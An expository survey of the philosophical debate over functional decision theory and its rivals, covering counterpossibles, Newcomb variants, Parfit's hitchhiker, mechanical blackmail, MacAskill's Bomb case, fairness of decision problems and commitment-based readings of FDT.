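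Schwarz's remaining worry is about what else an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT recommends a different act. What FDT recommends is a general fact, not an event at a particular time and place, and he knows of no good account of how to suppose that such facts are different, even when they could be. Say that FDT recommends one act in Newcomb's problem and another in the termite problem. When an agent imagines a different recommendation in Newcomb's problem, can she assume that the one about termites stays the same? If she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares tell her to change everything that depends on the output and nothing else, but she can't do that until she knows what depends on it.

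### Does CDT suppose impossibilities too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has the same problem. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines proving the predictor wrong, and an FDT agent imagines having made different observations, but neither will happen. If an FDT agent cannot control her function because it has only one possible output, they say, then a CDT agent in a deterministic world cannot control her act either. Soares generalizes the point in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. Any deterministic algorithm that compares several acts will perform only one of them, so it has to imagine some impossibilities, and the question is which ones it should imagine. He admits that nobody yet knows how to respect logical dependencies in general, although it is possible in many simple cases.

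Schwarz denies that CDT supposes anything impossible, because a CDT agent only has to imagine that the predictor made a mistake. He says that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do not use impossible propositions, and that Pearl's plausibly does not either.

His argument is the stronger one, because there are different kinds of impossibility. If a deterministic agent had acted differently, either the past would have been different or a law of nature would have had an exception. Neither is a contradiction. Pearl's operator doesn't change arithmetic, so it doesn't produce contradictions such as round squares. A CDT agent can still be criticized for imagining that a perfect predictor erred, but that criticism concerns which possibilities she considers.

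Demski says the difficulty of defining counterpossibles is serious enough to seem damning if some other approach can avoid it, but argues that none can. His argument that CDT can't was that physics is mathematics, so questions about what would happen if one acted differently are ultimately about mathematics. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still say clearly what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and no longer endorses that argument.

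The argument about EDT is stronger. A computer program might be able to prove what it will do, and it would then have trouble conditioning on doing anything else. But this is a problem only for agents that can know their own choices by logic alone.

### Kocurek's two answers

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. Kocurek argues that most agents can do without counterpossibles, and that the rest may be able to use existing accounts of them.

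Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. The winning number could have been even, because the machine could have drawn an 8, but the number 7 could not have been even. The phrase "the agent's decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de re reading, it means the particular function she actually has, which could not have had a different output. On the de dicto reading, it means whichever function she has in each possible world, so its output could have been different, because she could have had a different function. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

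Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion problem and staying in Damascus. It also suits people, who rarely know what function they compute. The two readings are equivalent only for an agent who is certain that she would have kept her actual function whatever the output had been.

The de dicto reading works well for a predictor who examines the agent, but less well for some of FDT's other cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The twins choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT recommends cooperating because both twins compute the same function. But if the twins developed independently on opposite sides of the universe, like the human and alien calculators,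 a change in one twin's function would not have changed the other's. The de dicto reading therefore gives no reason to cooperate in this version. It avoids impossibility by giving up purely logical dependence.

Some agents do know their own function. Kocurek mentions people who have had years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and decision theorists who are certain they would follow a particular theory. The most important case is an artificial agent with access to its source code. These agents may need real counterpossibles, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of them. Some accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Others extend causal models to include facts that could not have been otherwise, which is close to what FDT's graph already does.

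Kocurek himself treats a counterpossible as a change in what words mean, and uses this to answer Schwarz's worry about coherence. An agent who supposes "A and not-A" seems to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. But her "not" may differ from the one in the laws of probability. An intuitionist logician, for example, uses "not" in a way that lets her doubt some claims of the form "A or not-A". A theorist can use different symbols for the agent's "not" and the ordinary one, and the laws of probability still hold for the ordinary one. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent considers reinterpretations that make its first half true and checks whether they also make the second half true.

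This shows that she can suppose something impossible without making her probabilities incoherent. The appeal to Joyce's theorem still fails, because in blackmail cases the agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing without supposing that she refuses. The result also doesn't settle which arrows she should draw. She can reinterpret her own function so that it outputs "two boxes", and then either reinterpret the predictor's program to match or leave it alone. Kocurek says that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, and admits that the problem of counterpossibles in a sense remains. One suggestion in the article is to let artificial agents learn which graphs earn the most utility in typical situations. That might produce successful agents without explaining what the arrows represent.

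### MacAskill's objections and Demski's replies

MacAskill points out that a predictor can often predict a choice without modelling the agent's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box green because the agent loves green and will struggle to leave it behind. FDT seems to treat such predictions as merely correlated with the choice, and so to recommend two-boxing. With the usual payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. MacAskill concludes that FDT gives the intended answer in only a small minority of Newcomb problems. He doubts that the case for one-boxing ever depended on how the predictor worked.

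Defenders of FDT mostly accept that the agent should take both boxes in the Scottish case. A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* commented that the agent should take one box only if the prediction uses features that her choice controls. Her choice doesn't control her nationality or eye colour. Demski agrees that one-boxing may be wrong when the predictor's methods are this weak, but has an intuition that FDT two-boxes too often.

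Demski also suggests that nationality could matter a little. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up reading a certain fairy tale, and that this has something to do with why one of them takes both boxes. If she took one box instead, the other readers might too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction. But FDT doesn't determine whether their choices would change with hers. The example supports MacAskill's complaint that, without an account of logical dependence, FDT is only a "promissory note".

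Demski replies that CDT also takes its graph as given, and doubts that causal arrows are always easier to find. If a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, the simulation changes its move whenever the robot does. The robot may find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than to learn that the two are running on separate computers. So ordinary methods of finding causes might pick up some logical dependencies, but Demski warns that this would be an accident and that the results might not suit FDT.

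MacAskill next objects that FDT draws a sharp line between lesions and predictors where there is none. Suppose a physical condition makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the condition works through another person, who checks for it and fills the box if she finds it. FDT should still recommend two-boxing, because she is only reading a physical sign, like the predictor who goes by eye colour. MacAskill presumes that it will switch to one-boxing because someone is making a prediction. His other example is harder to answer. If the condition gradually became more complicated until it amounted to a model of the agent's reasoning, at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

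Demski replies that every theory that maximizes expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their ranking. But the choice between those acts hardly matters, whereas adding an arrow to FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem turns a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing.

Demski's other comparison, with a CDT agent who is unsure of the causal structure, is more helpful. An FDT agent who is unsure whether the prediction depends on her function can weight two graphs by their probabilities, one with an arrow from the function to the prediction and one without. Her estimates then change smoothly with those probabilities, and she should one-box if she thinks the arrow is more than about 0.1% likely to exist. But she can only be unsure about the arrow if there is a fact about whether it exists, which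 MacAskill also disputes.

MacAskill imagines two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other comes from a foreign country and shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not, so it displays −7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is true. If he is right, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

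Another commenter replied that the calculators need only match under some translation, just as an agent's "two boxes" matches her simulation's "deux boîtes". This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's response to each output shows how to translate it. But some translation can be found for almost anything. MacAskill notes that on most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and this could affect which boxes she took.

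Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. The problem does not arise in some simplified models, such as modal updateless decision theory, in which a program works out which outcomes count as possible from what it can prove. Demski also argues that anyone who explains the mind in terms of computation needs facts about which computations a physical process performs, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. Those facts would not be enough for FDT, which also requires facts about what else would be different if a computation had a different result.

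## Choosing after seeing what was predicted, and whether FDT agents do better

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing inside box B. If she can look first, FDT disagrees with EDT as well as CDT, because it treats observations differently.

Agents who follow CDT or EDT condition on what they see, discarding every possibility that conflicts with it, and compare their acts within what remains. An FDT agent uses what she sees to pick which variable to set. Her model has a separate variable for the output of her decision function on each input, such as FDT(P, G, full) for what she does on seeing a full box and FDT(P, G, empty) for an empty one. When she sees a full box, she sets FDT(P, G, full) and leaves her other probabilities as they were before she looked. The evidence affects her choice, because a different observation would lead her to set a different variable and perhaps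 to act differently. But when she compares outputs, she also counts the situations in which she would have seen something else.

### Transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent Newcomb problem from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees the million conditions on it, values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only box B at $1,000,000, and so takes both. A predictor who knows this will almost never fill box B for such an agent.

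In FDT's graph, an arrow runs from FDT(P, G, full) to the prediction. The prediction determines what the agent sees, and therefore which of her two variables controls her act. Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. The possible outputs on seeing it full are worth:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

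One-boxing is better whatever q is. An agent facing an empty box B has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1, which makes the totals $990,010 and $11,000. (The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00". It also leaves the condition OBS = full in its formula for this case, although the sums ignore it. Applying the condition would bring back CDT's answer.)

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people would take both boxes here. They reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safely in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents would refuse, and the driver leaves them to die. An FDT agent pays. If death costs $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges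 payers and refusers equally often, the output "pay" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while "refuse" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

In both the hitchhiker case and the transparent-box case, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay but the agent with transparent boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because the desert is more vivid and cheating a rescuer seems immoral. The similarity is a good reason to treat the cases alike, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should give up the $1,000. A causal theorist can say that paying the driver is decent but does not serve the hitchhiker's own interests.

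They also argue from precommitment. With advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to take one box. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is rational to act as though you had. An FDT agent does so without a contract. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B, though information should not make a rational agent expect to do worse.

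A related argument is that CDT is not reflectively stable, meaning that it does not recommend its own continued use. A CDT agent who could reprogram herself would stop using CDT when the prediction of her choice is still to come, but keep using it when the prediction has already been made. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, though they note that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents may be inconsistent over time. Those theorists can agree that an agent should bind herself before the prediction but deny that an unbound agent should act as if she were bound, because only the early contract causes the prediction.

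### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

In mechanical blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer holds information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop it herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

After the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay $1,000 to save $1,000,000. The FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs when she receives the letter, and that output also affects whether the letter comes. Suppose the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay, and mistakenly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs an average of e × $1,000,000, so an FDT agent refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. For example, refusing costs an average of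 $900 at 0.09% and $1,100 at 0.11%. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, at which refusing would cost only $110.) If the rate is 0.09%, an FDT agent who receives the letter refuses, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an FDT agent to choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, rather than one output at a time. They think this matters only in problems with several agents and leave it out for simplicity.

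Schwarz imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer only $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are less likely to receive threats, but this seems irrelevant to Schwarz because the man has already received one. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

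If the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse to pay. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, argues that weighing ruin against $1 tempts readers to choose whatever feels safe. But Schwarz's objection applies just as well to a demand for $1,000.

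### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

The best-known case of this kind is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

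CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her function output "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. MacAskill's argument against this runs as follows:

1. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would give her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
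2. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left contains a bomb and that Right costs $100.
3. Losing $100 is better for her than burning to death.
4. So she should take Right, and FDT is wrong.

One objection to premise 2 is that nobody should be completely certain of such things. MacAskill answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. Nobody disputes premise 3, so the argument depends on Guaranteed Payoffs itself.

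Commenters on the critique point out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver, since a hitchhiker at the cash machine knows she is safe. The MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a bet in which a predictor offers two dollars to one on a fair coin, but pays winners only if they would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay after losing gains an average of 50 cents for each dollar she stakes. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so she can't collect when she wins. These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but someone who already thinks the hitchhiker should refuse to pay will accept that.

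Demski defends Left by judging it from before the prediction is made. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. If she would take Right on seeing the note, she almost certainly pays $100. If she would take Left, she has one chance in 10^24 of burning, an expected loss of D ÷ 10^24 dollars. Left is better unless D is more than 10^26, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output in dollars. Someone who would not accept any chance of burning to death to save $100 should take Right, even according to FDT.

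Demski compares complaints about taking Left to those of a gambler who lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The cases differ because the agent in Bomb can still take the other box, while the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have landed.

MacAskill objects that using one's earlier probabilities to maximize expected utility leads to silly choices. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski replies that she should use those earlier probabilities to evaluate policies, and that "order whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado", so she should order hummus. In ordinary cases like this one, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same act as updating on the evidence. The acts differ when something in the world depends on what she would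 do after a different observation.

### What the simulated agent sees

Bomb does not specify whether the simulated agent also sees a bomb and a note. A commenter on MacAskill's critique considers both possibilities. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. She should take Right, and FDT can also recommend this, because her output on seeing a bomb does not affect the prediction.

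If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent may not know whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and if she is simulated, the simulation will end whatever she does. The commenter notes that updateless decision theory cannot express this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark which person in them is "me". Another commenter replies that even a selfish agent would have committed to Left before opening her eyes, which is true, but this agent made no such commitment.

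*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 post, uses this uncertainty to defend taking Left. It compares Bomb to waking in one of two identical rooms after a coin flip, where a box pays $10,000 after heads and costs $100 after tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. The sleeper cannot tell how the coin landed, so it makes no sense to ask what to do "if the coin came up tails". The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he describes the agent as knowingly burning to death, because for all she knows she is the simulation, which cannot burn.

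A commenter on the post asks what happens if the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating her. The agent then has no reason to think she might be a simulation, yet FDT still seems to recommend Left. This is a serious problem for the defence, because FDT bases its recommendation on what determines the prediction, not on the agent's uncertainty about whether she is a simulation.

Another commenter raises a problem with the note by considering an agent whose policy is to do the opposite of whatever prediction it reports. No predictor could always leave her a truthful note and still be nearly always right. The problem therefore has to restrict when notes appear or which prediction they report, and we need those details to apply a theory that evaluates whole policies. One can repair Bomb by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on reading "I predicted Right", and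 leave the note and the bomb only if the forecast is Right. MacAskill's objection still applies to that version.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, revived the dispute in June 2026. He stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. A reader on LessWrong answers that if she can notice this difference and act on it, the simulation will no longer predict her well.

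He also gives a case with no note. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it predicts would, thirty years later, painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. If the agent values waking more than her leg, FDT tells her to cut it off. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money and nobody receives it. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because of what the driver predicted, rather than because she owes the driver something, needs to explain why this agent should keep her leg.

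### Fair problems and Procreation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more utility. They suggest it would be strange to hope that a beloved daughter never learns the correct theory of rationality. They admit that no theory wins everywhere, because a mind reader could pay people to follow EDT. Their claim covers only "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

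Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and they give an example of why it is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. This seems unfair, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. A fair comparison would presumably punish the CDT agent for acting the same way as a copy of herself, but they don't know how to convert problems like this in general.

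Whether FDT does better also depends on when the problem begins. If mechanical blackmail begins when the letter arrives, the outcome depends only on whether the agent pays, and CDT does better. FDT does better only if the problem begins before the prediction. Demski makes the starting point explicit with a game tree, a diagram that shows every possible move and chance event, with a payoff at the end of each path. The agent's theory can affect her payoff only through her moves, so the tree cannot represent unfair problems. An FDT agent then aims to find the best strategy for the whole tree. This gives "more utility" a precise meaning for a single player, but critics do not accept that an agent halfway through the tree should still have that aim.

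Bentham's Bulldog calls Newcomb's problem unfair because it also ties money to how people decide, and notes that in the actual world academic philosophers scorn FDT's followers. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply from 2026, defends the idea of fair problems by arguing that for every problem that pays only CDT's followers, one can invent another that pays only FDT's, so such problems favour neither theory. This is a good reason to ignore invented punishments, but it doesn't settle which disputed problems are fair.

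In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents.

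In Schwarz's comparison, the CDT agent's father followed FDT. The agent exists because his father accepted a miserable life, but the agent declines to do the same. If his father had also followed CDT, the agent would probably never have been born. A defender of FDT can therefore call the comparison unfair in the same way as the game against the FDT agent's copy. But this does not answer Schwarz's wider point that a son who follows CDT today does not change which theory his father followed, and that under FDT he should give up his happiness for the sake of something already settled.

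### Ways of measuring success

Schwarz distinguishes two ways to compare agents. Among agents who have already received a blackmail letter, or can see a million dollars in box B, those who follow CDT do better. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better because they receive fewer letters and see more full boxes. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would care about the lifetime total, but which agent did better would still depend on the environment.

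That engineer could also change what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares think similar problems are common. One of their examples is a person who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped gym session at $1,000. If she sees no relevant difference between this week's decision and next week's, then under FDT she should treat them as one decision and go to the gym.

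MacAskill finds several measures in their paper, including averages over repeated problems, utility in practice, and utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks they mostly mean the utility someone would get from following a theory throughout her life. FDT would then answer a different question from CDT. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a standard for right acts need not be a good procedure for making decisions. The best procedure for a human would be a set of rough rules, since nobody could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment.

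He adds that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what the world is like. If she might carry a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A commenter rightly objects that her theory cannot affect whether she has the gene, so this hope would just be managing the news.

MacAskill's alternative is "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal effects. On this view, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, at least if others can tell what sort of person she is. Global CDT treats blackmail and the hitchhiker the same way. It explains much of FDT's appeal without recommending that an agent choose to burn to death. But an agent's character can't influence a twin on the other side of the universe any more than her act can, so global CDT gives her no reason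 to become a cooperator in that case.

Demski answers that a global theory can evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input, and that "Left" is the best output in Bomb. On his view, the best procedure should select the best policy, which should select the best acts. He also appeals to reflective stability, since CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT for later problems. Bentham's Bulldog replies that FDT's defenders need an argument that beneficial dispositions are always rational. Otherwise, people who refuse blackmail may simply be benefiting from irrationality.

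*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites a result that depends less on one's choice of measure. In a 2021 article, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a CDT agent who faces a reliable predictor and willingly takes a bet that loses money on average. This counts against CDT, but not specifically in favour of FDT, because an EDT agent would account for the predictor's reliability and decline the bet.

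### Commitments and games

A compromise proposed in July 2026 treats FDT as a theory of commitment. An agent resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and keeps to this even when it hurts her. She can then admit that taking Left is irrational and still take it, out of loyalty to her earlier plan.

This removes much of the disagreement over the word "rational", but CDT and FDT still differ. A CDT agent has a causal reason to make the resolution only for predictions that come after it. If the predictor in Bomb examined her before she made the resolution, CDT gives her no reason to include that prediction. FDT's recommendation does not depend on when she made the resolution.

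*Pragmatic FDT* starts from CDT instead. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then uses ordinary evidence, such as tests and track records, to look for processes that match her own decision-making once she relabels their inputs and outputs. She departs from CDT only if acting on such a match has higher expected utility, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. This avoids the need for a general theory of counterpossibles, but it leaves a good deal to the agent's judgement.

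The post also recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. The predictor becomes an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data but loses money if the company refuses to pay. She therefore attacks only companies she expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost always safe, but it loses its data if she misjudges it. The post concludes that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and it doubts that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct. The anonymous correspondent in MIRI's 2017 exchange had similarly suggested that FDT might be a way of specifying ambiguous games so that standard methods give the right answer.

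The comparison makes the policy of refusing easier to understand. But a real company usually has a causal reason to refuse as well, since other extortionists may hear that it refused. MacAskill removed that reason from Bomb by making the agent the last person alive.
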